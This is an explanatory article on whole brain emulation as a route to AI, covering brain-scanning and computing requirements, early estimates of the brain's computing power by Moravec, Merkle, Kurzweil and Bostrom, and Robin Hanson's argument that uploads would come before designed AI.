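# Whole brain emulation as a route to AI, and why it is no longer expected to come first

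## What a brain emulation is and what building one requires

Whole brain emulation (WBE) is the proposal to scan a brain in fine detail and run a working model of it on a computer. Nobody has done this for a human or mouse brain. From the late 1980s, some futurists, economists and scientists expected WBE to produce human-level machine intelligence, and some expected it to do so before anyone learned how to design an intelligent program. Part of the attraction was that copying a brain would not require understanding everything about how it works. The most capable AI systems came instead from trained networks, which are artificial neural networks that acquire their connection strengths by learning from data, with no measurements from any brain.

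The usual definitions come from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a workshop at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) kept those definitions and surveyed the field again.

### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell that passes on electrical signals. Branches called dendrites collect its inputs, and a thin fibre called the axon carries its output. Some axons run from the brain to the lower spinal cord. When the inputs push the voltage across the cell's membrane past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a pulse lasting roughly a millisecond that travels down the axon. At synapses, where the axon meets other cells, the spike usually releases chemicals that raise or lower the next cell's voltage, making that cell more or less likely to fire.

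Most neurons are quiet most of the time. In the human recordings that Zanichelli and colleagues cite, cells in the cortex and hippocampus often average 0.5 to 4 spikes a second, though some cortical cells reach 10 to 20 or more during a task. Slower chemical signals, including hormones and neuromodulators such as dopamine, change how whole populations of neurons respond.

The brain's synapses and wiring also change with use. These changes, called plasticity, are how the brain learns and remembers. Some synapses strengthen or weaken within minutes, while the growth and loss of branches can take days or weeks. A common rule in models strengthens a synapse when the sending cell fires tens of milliseconds before the receiving cell, and weakens it when the order is reversed. A scan records the brain at a single instant, so a model needs the rules of change as well as the wiring to go on learning.

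The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons, with about 69 billion in the cerebellum at the back of the head and about 16 billion in the cerebral cortex. It also has 84 billion or so other cells, according to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*; most are glia, which support neurons and somewhat influence their activity. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the 86 billion figure to a study of four male brains and calculated that a sample this small can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion. A second study, of five elderly women, gives an average between about 61 and 73 billion. Estimates for synapses run from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. An error of a quarter in the neuron count hardly matters for emulation, because the uncertainty about how much detail to model inside each neuron is far larger.

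### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom took the word "emulation" from computer science, where an emulator is a program that reproduces the low-level workings of another machine so that it can run that machine's software. In their usage, a simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those results, at some chosen level of detail.

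Sandberg and Bostrom also define simulation and emulation formally. Suppose a brain has a state *x* that changes from moment to moment according to a rule *f*, given inputs *I*, so that *x*(t+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(t)), and its output is some function of that state. A model with its own state *X* and rule *F* simulates the brain if, starting from a matching state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the brain if, in addition, *F* is the same rule as *f* once each state of the model has been paired with a state of the brain. Taken strictly, this definition is too demanding, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny initial differences grow until the model and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise.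 Such an emulation would do things the person might well have done, but it would not predict the person's actual behavior days ahead.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can learn the writer's style and opinions and write convincing new entries. But the diary holds far less information than the writer's brain, and many different brains could have produced the same pages. If asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, the model will probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory from the stored trace, or report that there was none. The example concerns fidelity to one writer, not how clever the language model is. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), makes the related point with aircraft, which fly without feathers or flapping wings.

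Neuroscientists now train large networks to predict how real neurons will respond to stimuli such as film clips. These networks are closer to the line between simulation and emulation, but under the definitions above they are simulations, however well they predict, unless their internal steps match the brain's. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists are divided over whether such models will help explain how brains work.

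Researchers don't agree on what an emulation must contain. Schons would require a wiring diagram, some non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity arising from these, and plasticity. Schons finds no existing model of any animal that has all of them. Zanichelli and colleagues count an emulation as "whole" if it includes at least 90 percent of the neurons in the brain being emulated.

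### A human brain, or one person's brain

Sandberg and Bostrom rank their criteria for success, the lowest of which is an inventory of parts. Higher up is a species-generic emulation, which shows the full range of typical human behaviour and the full human capacity to learn, but isn't a copy of any particular person. An individual emulation, which is what people usually mean by an upload, resembles one particular brain more than any other and keeps most of that person's memories and skills.

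Either a generic emulation or an upload of a particular person would count as a route to AI. A generic emulation that could learn whatever people can learn would already be a human-level machine intelligence, though it might need an education first. An upload of a trained engineer would already have the engineer's training. Whether the upload is conscious, or is the same person as the original, doesn't affect whether it counts as AI, and Sandberg and Bostrom set those questions aside. A model that did no more than drift in and out of realistic slow-wave sleep would meet one of their lower criteria but be of no use as an intelligence.

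*Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a discussion guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, also includes looser possibilities, such as copies that can do some human tasks but are otherwise alien. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic because no single brain will yield enough data, so researchers will have to pool measurements from many.

### Scanning, translating and running

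According to Sandberg and Bostrom, building a brain emulation requires the ability to scan brain tissue, translate the images into a model, and run the model.

A scan has to resolve very small structures throughout the brain. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) across, and the gap between the two sides of a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. Researchers therefore want each image point to cover a cube 10 to 20 nanometres on a side. A human brain contains about 1.5 × 10^20 of the 20-nanometre cubes.

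No known method obtains images like these from a living brain. An ordinary light microscope cannot distinguish objects closer together than about 250 nanometres, and in a living mouse brain scattered light blurs individual cells below a depth of 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Functional MRI can image through the skull but averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. Electron microscopes have the resolution but can image only a very thin slice or an exposed surface. So technicians fix the brain with chemicals, remove it, stain it with heavy metals and cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, or shave the block away layer by layer and photograph each new face. Expansion microscopy, which swells tissue in a gel until light microscopes can resolve synapses, also starts from fixed and sliced tissue. Sandberg and Bostrom mention that tiny medical devices might one day take the measurements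 from inside a living brain, but they built their plan around what they call "slice-and-dice", which destroys the original brain.

Translation begins with software that aligns the images, follows each neuron from one to the next, and marks the synapses. An axon one millimetre long can cross 50,000 images, and a single tracing error can attach the rest of it to the wrong cell, so people still have to proofread the results. This process produces a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses that connect them.

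A connectome shows that one cell contacts another but leaves out much of what determines the effect of that contact, including how strong the synapse is, which receptors it has, and how readily the receiving cell fires. A model needs these properties as parameters, but electron microscope images contain little of the molecular information needed to set them. Some can perhaps be inferred from anatomy. In one experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the size of a synapse in mouse cortex reliably predicted its strength. Researchers adjust the remaining parameters until the model's activity matches recordings from living animals. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore treat recording live activity as a core capability, alongside mapping structure.

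Quite different parameter settings can produce the same neural activity, so a model that matches the recordings may still have the wrong internal causes, and an emulation by definition needs the right ones. Experiments that switch particular neurons on or off can rule out some settings, but they are feasible only in animals. Recording every neuron in a human brain is also infeasible, so a human emulation would have to infer most of its parameters from dead tissue, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

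Running the model means repeatedly computing each neuron's next state from its present state and its inputs. The model also needs something to sense and something to move, because brains deprived of sensation or movement lose function over time. The plans therefore include a simulated body in a simulated environment, or a robot. People disagree about how good the body has to be. Some point out that motor skills are tuned to particular limbs and that hormones shape temperament. Others reply that people who lose limbs or hear through electronic implants remain themselves. For a route to AI, an approximate body seems sufficient, since a generic worker does not need a replica of the original one.

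### Computing speed and memory

A computer running a brain emulation needs enough speed and memory. Speed is measured in FLOP/s (FLOPS in older sources), the number of arithmetic operations performed each second. Memory has to hold the current state of every neuron and synapse while the emulation runs. Both requirements depend heavily on the choice of neuron model.

A point neuron ignores the cell's shape and treats it as a single unit. The simplest common version, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, has one equation:

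τ d*u*/dt = −(*u* − *u*_rest) + *R I*

Here *u* is the voltage, *I* the incoming current, *R* the membrane's resistance, and τ the time the voltage takes to leak back towards its resting value *u*_rest. When *u* crosses a threshold, the model records a spike and resets the voltage. Each neuron requires roughly 4 to 40 operations per simulated millisecond, so running 86 billion neurons in real time requires between 3 × 10^14 and 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

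The synapses require more computation. If there are 100 trillion of them and the program updates each one every tenth of a millisecond, a typical time step, it must perform 10^18 updates a second, each taking at least one operation. Schons estimates that a human-scale model built from very simple neurons would need about 10^19 FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Programs that update a synapse only when a spike arrives could cut the arithmetic by a few orders of magnitude, because real neurons seldom fire.

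A multi-compartment model divides the cell into many parts, each with its own voltage and currents, and lets current flow between neighbouring parts. This allows it to represent the computing that dendrites do on their own, which a point neuron cannot. For example, a branch can produce a local spike or respond differently when two inputs arrive together. Each compartment commonly uses the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which track the channels that let sodium and potassium ions through the membrane. These equations take from a few hundred to more than a thousand operations per millisecond. Two to five compartments may be enough for many purposes, though some models use thousands. The five-compartment version in Zanichelli and colleagues' estimates still leaves out long-term plasticity, so a brain emulated this way could not form new memories.

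Memory is now a tighter constraint than processor speed. Over recent decades, peak processor speed has grown about threefold every two years, while the speed at which chips fetch data from memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed at which they exchange it with other chips 1.4-fold. A leading AI chip holds 288 gigabytes, so an emulation that needed one petabyte would fill about 3,500 chips. Neurons on each chip would constantly have to send spikes to neurons on the others, and much of the hardware would spend its time waiting for data.

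### Three claims that come apart

Discussions of emulation often run together three claims, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for the others.

Whole brain emulation is possible only if, among other things, a computer can compute whatever brain activity matters for behaviour and the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that a modeller can leave out detail below some level. Lasers have scale separation, since one can predict the beam without following every atom, but turbulent fluids do not. If brains turned out to be like turbulent fluids in this respect, a model that stopped at neurons and synapses could never be an emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish eleven levels at which a modeller might stop, and which of them would suffice is still an open question.

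The second claim is that emulation would arrive before other forms of human-level AI. This forecast could be wrong even if the first claim is true and no one learns anything new about brains, because other approaches to AI could progress faster. Sandberg and Bostrom themselves named artificial intelligence as a technology that might overtake emulation.

The third claim is that knowledge of the brain helps to build AI. Such knowledge has a long and fairly good record of doing so. Today's artificial neural networks descend from a simplified mathematical neuron that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed in 1943. The term neuromorphic AI refers to borrowing a principle in this way without copying any particular brain. This requires no scan, and it can conflict with the second claim. Sandberg and Bostrom counted AI among the fields that might benefit from partial results on the way to emulation,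 and a discovery made halfway through the scanning work could let somebody else build AI first.

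## First estimates of the brain's computing power, 1988 to 1999

The idea of moving a mind out of its body is older than the electronic computer. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), the British physicist J. D. Bernal imagined surgeons transferring living brains into mechanical bodies and linking them together. Science fiction writers later imagined preserving the mind without the living brain. In Arthur C. Clarke's *The City and the Stars* (1956), a city's computer stores its citizens' minds and returns them to life in new bodies. Nobody could predict when this might become possible without an estimate of the brain's computing power to compare with the steadily rising speed of computers.

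Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, worked on estimating the brain's computing power for more than twenty years. According to his *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he began in the early 1970s, when he was trying to make a mainframe computer see in stereo and found it far too slow. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough and the field lacked only some theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec compared the switching operations in a brain with those in computer circuits and estimated the brain's power at about 10^12 operations a second, a million times that of the AI laboratories' machines. He raised the estimate to 10^13 in his book *Mind Children* (1988) and to 10^14 a decade later.

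### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec usually gave computer speeds in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one basic step of a program, such as adding two numbers or fetching a value from memory. One MIPS is roughly comparable to a million FLOP/s, though only some instructions do arithmetic.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina because engineers had already written programs that did a similar job. The human retina is less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, and has about 100 million neurons. Its light-sensitive cells pass signals through intermediate layers to about a million ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. Each of these axons reports an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. Overall, the retina seems to process about ten million-point images a second.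 Robot vision programs took about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement in comparable video, so matching the retina would take:

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 10^9 instructions a second = 1,000 MIPS

The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If all brain tissue computes at the same rate for its volume, the whole brain comes to:

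1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 10^8 MIPS = 10^14 instructions a second

The programs may not do everything the retina does, and if they leave out half of its work, the estimate for the whole brain is also half what it should be. The scaling is even less certain. Moravec gives counts of 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, a factor of 1,000, and scaling by neuron count would give 10^12. He preferred to scale by volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. Their size is a reason to think they do more computing, but it doesn't establish how much more.

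Moravec used chess to check his estimate. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers spent about 16,000 instructions on each position, so Deep Blue's special chips were equivalent to an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth, which would make the close match consistent with the estimate. But he had no independent measure of Kasparov's efficiency, and a brain estimate ten times higher or lower would have fit the match equally well if he had assumed a different efficiency.

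To estimate when computers would reach his target of 100 million MIPS, Moravec plotted the computing power that $1,000 would buy from 1900 onwards. It had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. The best supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of the target, but he saw no reason to use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when people were plentiful and inexpensive. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense once the computers running them cost about $1,000, and he expected home computers to reach the target before 2030. *Mind Children* had given much the same date, 2020 or 2030, for a machine a tenth as powerful at ten times the price. Moravec could raise the target without postponing the date because computing had become cheaper faster than he expected.

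### Energy and synapses

Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at Xerox, tried a method that needed no comparison with computer vision. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, calculated how many nerve signals the brain's energy supply could support. The brain uses about 25 watts, and Merkle allowed 10 of them for useful computing. In an axon with an insulating sheath, a spike jumps between gaps in the insulation about a millimetre apart. At each jump it discharges a stretch of membrane that behaves like a small capacitor, and the cell has to recharge it. With a capacitance *C* of 9 × 10^-13 farads and a voltage *V* of 0.11 volts, one jump costs:

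½ *C V*² ≈ 5 × 10^-15 joules

Ten watts can therefore power at most 2 × 10^15 jumps a second. Merkle converted jumps into synapse operations using the time people take to recognise an image, which is about a tenth of a second. At a millisecond per synapse, a signal can cross at most 100 synapses in that time. It also travels about 100 millimetres, so it meets roughly one synapse per millimetre. Since a jump covers about a millimetre, one jump corresponds to roughly one synapse operation.

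Merkle chose small gaps in the insulation, which use the least energy, so that the result would be an upper bound on the number of signals. A computer may need many arithmetic steps to reproduce what a synapse and the receiving cell do with one signal, so an emulation could need far more than 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s without contradicting Merkle's physics.

Merkle also based an estimate on the retina. He assumed 100 additions, repeated 100 times a second, for each of the million axons in the optic nerve, which gives the retina 10^10 operations a second, ten times Moravec's figure. He then scaled this up by the number of nerve cells in the brain, which his textbook put between 10^10 and 10^12, and got 10^12 to 10^14 operations a second. Combining these results with a simple count of synapses, he concluded that the brain's raw power lay between 10^13 and 10^16 operations a second.

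Synapse counting, the easiest method to explain, multiplies the number of synapses by the number of signals each handles per second. The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil used it in a magazine column, *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence* (Kurzweil, 1992), and repeated the result in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). The philosopher Nick Bostrom, later a co-author of the Oxford roadmap, used it in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), but also multiplied by the information in each signal, which he put at about 5 bits.

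| Estimate | Synapses | Signals a second at each synapse | Multiplier | Operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 10^15 | 10 | none | 10^16 |
| Kurzweil, 1992 and 1999 | 10^14 | 200 | none | 2 × 10^16 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 bits | 2.5 × 10^17, given as 10^17 |

### Why the answers differ

Merkle's and Kurzweil's estimates agree to within a factor of two partly by luck, since Merkle assumed ten times as many synapses but Kurzweil assumed that each handled twenty times as many signals a second. Rates of 100 or 200 signals a second look far too high as averages. At the 0.5 to 4 spikes a second common in human cortex, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would handle between 5 × 10^13 and 4 × 10^15 signals a second. Bostrom acknowledged that most of the inputs to his estimate seemed too high rather than too low.

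Most of the gap between 10^14 and 10^17 comes from a disagreement about what the program has to reproduce. Bostrom's 10^17 was for simulating each neuron individually. Moravec's 10^14 was for very efficient programs that imitate what a group of a thousand neurons does together, without modelling each one. It works out at 1,000 instructions a second per neuron, and Moravec wrote that this was "probably not enough to simulate an actual neuron", which can fire 1,000 precisely timed spikes in a second.

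Bostrom took these figures as the upper and lower bounds for human-level intelligence. He argued that the brain is highly redundant, since large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise, and that an efficient program could skip the repetition. He saw no reason why the retina should be more redundant than the cortex, and if anything expected the opposite, because evolution had probably optimised a low-level task like finding edges more thoroughly than higher thought. This is a reasonable argument that efficient programs might exist, but nobody had written one for any part of the cortex outside the simplest stages of perception.

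Simulating the brain's neurons could also take more computing power than the 10^17 estimate, because Bostrom assumed that a simplified unit could stand in for each cell. Detailed models needed much more computation. In an April 1985 *Byte* article, quoted in the Physics Forums thread *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, John Stevens considered a full simulation of one nerve cell in the retina. Simulating ten milliseconds of its activity would require solving about 500 nonlinear equations 100 times, which would take a Cray supercomputer at least several minutes. If it took three minutes, simulating one cell in real time would require 18,000 Crays, and the retina has millions of cells. Yet Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, estimated that a single average supercomputer could do the job of the entire retina. Both could be right, because Stevens was considering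 how to simulate the cell's electrical machinery, while Moravec was considering only how to reproduce its useful output.

### A plan for scanning a human brain

A fast enough computer would still need a program. In a technical report for Xerox, *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures* (1989), Merkle worked out how researchers might obtain the brain's wiring diagram with modest improvements to existing equipment. He wrote in the abstract that a complete analysis of the connections in a human brain was "only a few decades away".

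The plan was to cut the brain into about 70,000 sections, each a micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) thick and spanning the whole organ. A thousand electron microscopes would image them over three years. Since a section that thick contains many overlapping fibres, the microscopes would view it from about 300 angles, and software would reconstruct the interior, as a hospital CT scanner does with X-rays. This would produce 1.3 × 10^21 image points, each a cube 10 nanometres on a side. To finish on schedule, each microscope would have 2.4 milliseconds to capture each image of an area a tenth of a millimetre wide. Merkle suggested mounting the sections on a spinning disk and letting the microscope follow them like the needle of a record player.

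The raw images would take up about 10^22 bits, which was too much to store, so computers would analyse them as they arrived and keep only a "stick figure" of each neuron, recording its branches, its type, and the position, type and estimated strength of its synapses. At 100 bits for each of 10^15 synapses, that comes to 10^17 bits, which would fit on optical tape costing less than $100 million.

Merkle estimated that the microscopes would cost about half a billion dollars. The obstacle was image analysis, which would have cost $340 billion at 1989 computing prices, assuming 10,000 operations per image point. He assumed that computing would keep getting a hundred times cheaper every decade, which would bring this down to $3.4 billion after ten years and $34 million after twenty. He therefore thought the whole project would cost less than a billion dollars within one to two decades.

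The physical steps were ambitious extensions of what microscopists could already do. The plan called for sections measuring 14 by 18 centimetres, while the largest anyone had made measured 12 by 16 millimetres. But no software had yet reconstructed any neural tissue fully automatically. The closest success was a network of capillaries, which are much easier to pick out. Merkle argued that computers would eventually trace neurons because people could, but conceded that he could not tell from this argument whether it would take a few years or a few centuries. He was optimistic because of the progress of projects at the time, and proposed starting with a cube of tissue a tenth of a millimetre on a side, which he expected to take perhaps a decade.

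Merkle's forecast of "a few decades" was for the map. He left most of the question of function for later, saying that a proper treatment would double the length of the paper. He expected that stains binding to particular molecules would show which membranes could fire and which receptors a synapse had, and he thought this information, together with the wiring, would eventually be enough for a working model.

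### Moravec's robot surgeon

*Mind Children* describes a more dramatic way to upload a person. The patient lies awake on an operating table, beside a computer with the capacity of a human brain but no program to run. A robot surgeon opens the skull and rests a hand covered in microscopic instruments on the brain's surface. In *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure*, a short web summary, the hand divides into billions of fingers fine enough to monitor every exposed cell. The surgeon measures the outermost cells and writes a program that behaves as they do.

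In the passage, which The New York Review of Books quotes, the patient then tests the program by pressing a button that makes electrodes replace the real cells' signals with the simulation's. Releasing the button returns control to the cells. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the redundant cells and starts on the next layer. Eventually the skull is empty and the patient, who has never lost consciousness, is running on the computer.

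People often retell the procedure as a replacement of neurons one at a time. They have mainly used it in arguments about personal identity, because there is no obvious moment when the original person dies and a copy takes over. It would be much harder to carry out than Merkle's plan, because the surgeon must record what every cell does in a living brain. It also requires a robot with more than human skill and a computer as powerful as a brain, so it is hard to read as an account of how machine intelligence would begin. A program that replaces a patch of living tissue must also send its neighbours correctly timed signals, which by Moravec's own reckoning would probably take more than 1,000 instructions a second per neuron.

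### Hardware for any AI, or a specification for a copy

Forecasters can use an estimate of the brain's computing power to predict roughly when computers will be fast enough to run *some* program as capable as a person. Counting only the brain's useful output, as Moravec did, makes sense for this purpose. But the resulting estimate is a poor guide to the computing power needed to run a copy of a brain. Schons's estimate for a model made of very simple neurons, 10^19 FLOP/s, is 100,000 times Moravec's.

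With computing power doubling every 12 to 18 months, an estimate of the brain's computing power that is a thousand times too low makes a forecast only 10 to 15 years too early. That may be why people were willing to publish dates based on such rough estimates. But the doubling does not reduce the effect of errors about the software.

Another writer, Thomas Donaldson, asked Merkle what his number signified. Merkle replied in *Re: Brain Computational Memory Limits* (1989), a post to an online discussion group, that its most important implication was that hardware would outperform the brain by a large margin in the not-too-distant future. He treated copying the brain as a fallback. If nobody ever understood the brain's "grand pattern", engineers could still duplicate the function of each local part and connect the parts in the same way. He thought it more likely that people would combine what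 they learned from brains with what they learned from writing intelligent programs. He argued similarly in his scanning report that analysing natural intelligence might well be faster than rediscovering its principles from scratch.

Moravec used his estimate to predict when AI in general would arrive, and to explain why it had disappointed people so far. He pointed out that from 1960 to 1990 the computers available to AI programs had stayed at about 1 MIPS, roughly the power of an insect's nervous system. He expected the fastest progress in software to come from building robots that had to see and move in the physical world. He called the direct imitation of nervous systems "very slow", partly because examining working brains is so tedious, though he expected researchers to get occasional peeks from biology at the answers in "the back of the book". He forecast four generations of robots,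 the last of which would arrive between 2030 and 2040 and reason like people.

Bostrom also estimated when AI might arrive. He started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second, and calculated that machines would reach 10^14 between 2004 and 2008 and 10^17 between 2015 and 2024. For the software, he proposed using the brain's learning rules and its layout at birth, then letting the system learn from cameras, microphones and robot limbs. He thought this might require few facts about the brain, because the cortex seemed so adaptable. When experimenters rerouted visual signals into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that region became sensitive to visual features. His "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough in about fifteen years, and he specified that this would not require a biologically realistic model. He was relying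 on the claim, described earlier, that knowledge of the brain helps to build AI. He mentioned uploading only in a postscript from 2005, as "an extreme version" of the same approach. He doubted that backpropagation, the standard way to train artificial neural networks, would work well beyond a few thousand neurons, but it was later used to train the large networks that overtook emulation.

The hardware half of the forecast was accurate. In the 2005 postscript, Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second, passing Moravec's figure within the predicted years. He also reported no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. The hardware supposedly matched the power of a brain, but nobody knew how to write software that would give it general intelligence.

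Kurzweil came closest to using the number for both purposes. In 1992 he predicted that a personal computer built for neural networks would match the brain's speed in 2012, assuming that such machines would quadruple in power every 18 months. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* kept the same estimate of the brain but assumed slower growth, with power doubling every year, and moved the date to about 2020. He expected much of the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, which he described as copying a proven design. In the easier version, researchers would scan parts of a brain, work out the general pattern of connections in each region, and build artificial networks on the same plan. In the harder version, they would map every connection in one person's brain and recreate the person, memories included. He expected that MRI scanners would eventually be able to map a living brain in this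 detail.

Kurzweil (2000) argued that to copy a full brain, engineers would need to understand only its local processes, an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom later made central to their roadmap. He set an example of his own brain being copied in 2035, well after the date by which he expected sufficient hardware. Like Moravec and Bostrom, he expected brain research to contribute mainly by providing better designs for AI. The economist Robin Hanson, by contrast, had explicitly argued in a 1994 paper that uploads would come first.

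## The argument that uploads would come before other AI, 1994 to 2016

Hanson worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993, at the defence company Lockheed and then at NASA, and later became an economist. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, asked what would happen if engineers learned to copy human brains into computers before anyone could design a machine as intelligent as a person. The title is conditional, and most of the paper is about the society that would result. But he also gave reasons for expecting uploads to come first, and he developed them over the next two decades in talks, in posts on his blog *Overcoming Bias* and in the book *The Age of Em* (2016), "em" being his word for an emulated person. Put together, they make the following argument:

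1. To copy a brain, engineers need good models of its small parts and a record of how the parts are connected. They don't need a theory of how the whole brain produces intelligence.
2. Parallel computers, brain scanners and models of brain cells are all improving, and will plausibly be good enough within about a century.
3. People who are trying to design intelligence from scratch are making slow progress, and at the rate so far they will need two centuries or more.
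4. So the first machines with human-level intelligence will probably be uploads.

The 1994 paper contains the reasoning but none of the dates, which Hanson added later.

### How confident Hanson was

In 1994 Hanson wrote of uploads coming before other AI that "as scenarios go, this one seems rather likely". His evidence that AI was hard was his own impression from nine years in the field, and he acknowledged in a footnote that many AI researchers disagreed. He advised readers to diversify their savings before uploads drove wages down, and added that this would also help if AI arrived first.

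Hanson often set aside the question of how likely the scenario was. In 2006 he debated the paper with the bioethicist James Hughes, who had called it a "dismal, elitist utopia". In the published version, *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007), Hanson replied that he was mainly forecasting what would happen under the scenario, not recommending it. In a 2012 conference talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, he said he would not discuss feasibility or timing.

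The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2016), in *Book Review*, quotes Hanson as saying in the book that he expected his analysis to usefully inform at least 30 percent of future situations if his key assumptions held, and at least 10 percent regardless. If both figures are exact and the analysis is useless when the assumptions fail, they imply a probability of about one in three that the assumptions are true. This is only a rough estimate, because Hanson wrote "at least" both times.

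In his talk *The Age of Em*, Hanson said it wasn't obvious that the scenario would happen, but that it was "plausible enough to be worth considering". When the writer Calum Chace called his view of AI dogmatic, Hanson replied in *Chace on Age of Em* that judging one event more likely to come first was no more dogmatic than judging the opposite. He seems to have thought that uploads would probably come before designed AI, but to have been much less sure that the world he described would ever exist.

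### An economy of copied workers

The order mattered because uploads would be valuable workers only if no cheaper machine could already do their jobs. Hanson imagined an uploaded contract lawyer who agrees to be copied, provided the copy can earn enough to repay the loan for its hardware and still find life worth living. Such lawyers would keep copying themselves until wages fell to the lowest any of them would accept, and the same would happen in other trades. Since factories can build computers much faster than people can raise children, Hanson later estimated that the world economy, which now doubles about every 15 years, could double every month. Most uploads would be copies of the few hundred most productive people. Ordinary humans could no longer live on wages, but those who owned shares or land would become rich. The economist Bryan Caplan, who reviewed the book for Econlib in 2016,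 called the whole era "astronomically unlikely". He granted the technology for the sake of argument but attacked the economics, especially the monthly doubling, which he thought regulations and shortages of key resources would prevent.

### Copying a brain without understanding it

Hanson's main argument for the uploading route was a comparison with old software, which he explained to the science journalist John Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*. Suppose a useful program runs only on an old computer. To get the same service from a new computer, a programmer could watch the program, guess how it works and write another like it. Or the programmer could write an emulator that makes the new computer behave like the old one, and then move the program across unchanged. Writing the emulator requires understanding the old computer but not the program.

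In this comparison, the brain's cells are the old computer, and designing AI is like rewriting the program. Hanson expected researchers to identify small units, such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells, and work out how each unit's state changes as it interacts with the others. He thought good enough models must exist because physical interactions are local and brains withstand small disturbances. He conceded that such models might be hard to find.

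Comparing a brain to a computer makes uploading look easier than it is. A computer's program is separate from its circuits, but a brain stores what it has learned in the physical state of its synapses, so nobody can copy that learning without first measuring the brain in great detail.

The writer Tim Lee raised a more basic objection, which Hanson quoted and answered in *Signal Mappers Decouple*. Lee argued that engineers can emulate a computer because its designers wrote a specification of which details affect its operation, but nobody wrote one for the brain. Anyone modelling a natural system has to guess which details to leave out, and Lee expected the resulting small errors to grow until the whole model went wrong, as they do in long-range weather forecasts.

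Hanson replied that brains differ from weather because evolution shaped them to process signals. A device that processes signals works badly unless it keeps them apart from everything else going on inside it. A cell's signals should therefore depend on only a small fraction of its physical details, and a modeller can ignore the rest. As evidence, he cited the 200,000 people who had artificial ears, which work without simulating the biology of an ear. He also noted that people can do most jobs after a knock on the head or a moderate dose of a drug that interferes with the chemicals at their synapses.

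Lee answered that Hanson had changed his claim. According to Lee, Hanson had first said that engineers could simply scan the neurons and port them, but now wanted them to find out which signals mattered, which required understanding the brain in some detail. Hanson replied that his argument had only ever required decent models of each type of cell, and that neuroscientists already had good models of some types. The two disagreed partly about how much knowledge counts as understanding.

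Hanson's reply is a good reason to expect that simplified cell models exist, but he admitted that nobody knew how many signals such a model would have to track. Artificial ears are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they send signals to a living brain, which can learn to interpret them. An upload has no living brain to make up for poor models.

Hanson was also inconsistent about how accurate an upload had to be. He argued against Lee that the equivalent of a human brain on mild drugs would be "plenty sufficient" to replace workers. In his reply to Chace, he said that people on recreational drugs are quite good emulations of normal people but are worth much less in most jobs, and concluded that uploads would have to be better than that to be very useful. The stricter standard leaves less room for errors in the cell models.

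Hanson assumed that the first uploads would be black boxes, which their owners could switch on and off, copy, erase, and speed up or slow down, but would not know how to edit. Tom West, a reader commenting on Caplan's review at Econlib, could not imagine anyone emulating a whole brain without a vastly better understanding of every component. If West was right, AI designers might be able to use that understanding before anyone finished an upload, a possibility that received more attention after 2011.

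### Aircraft and birds

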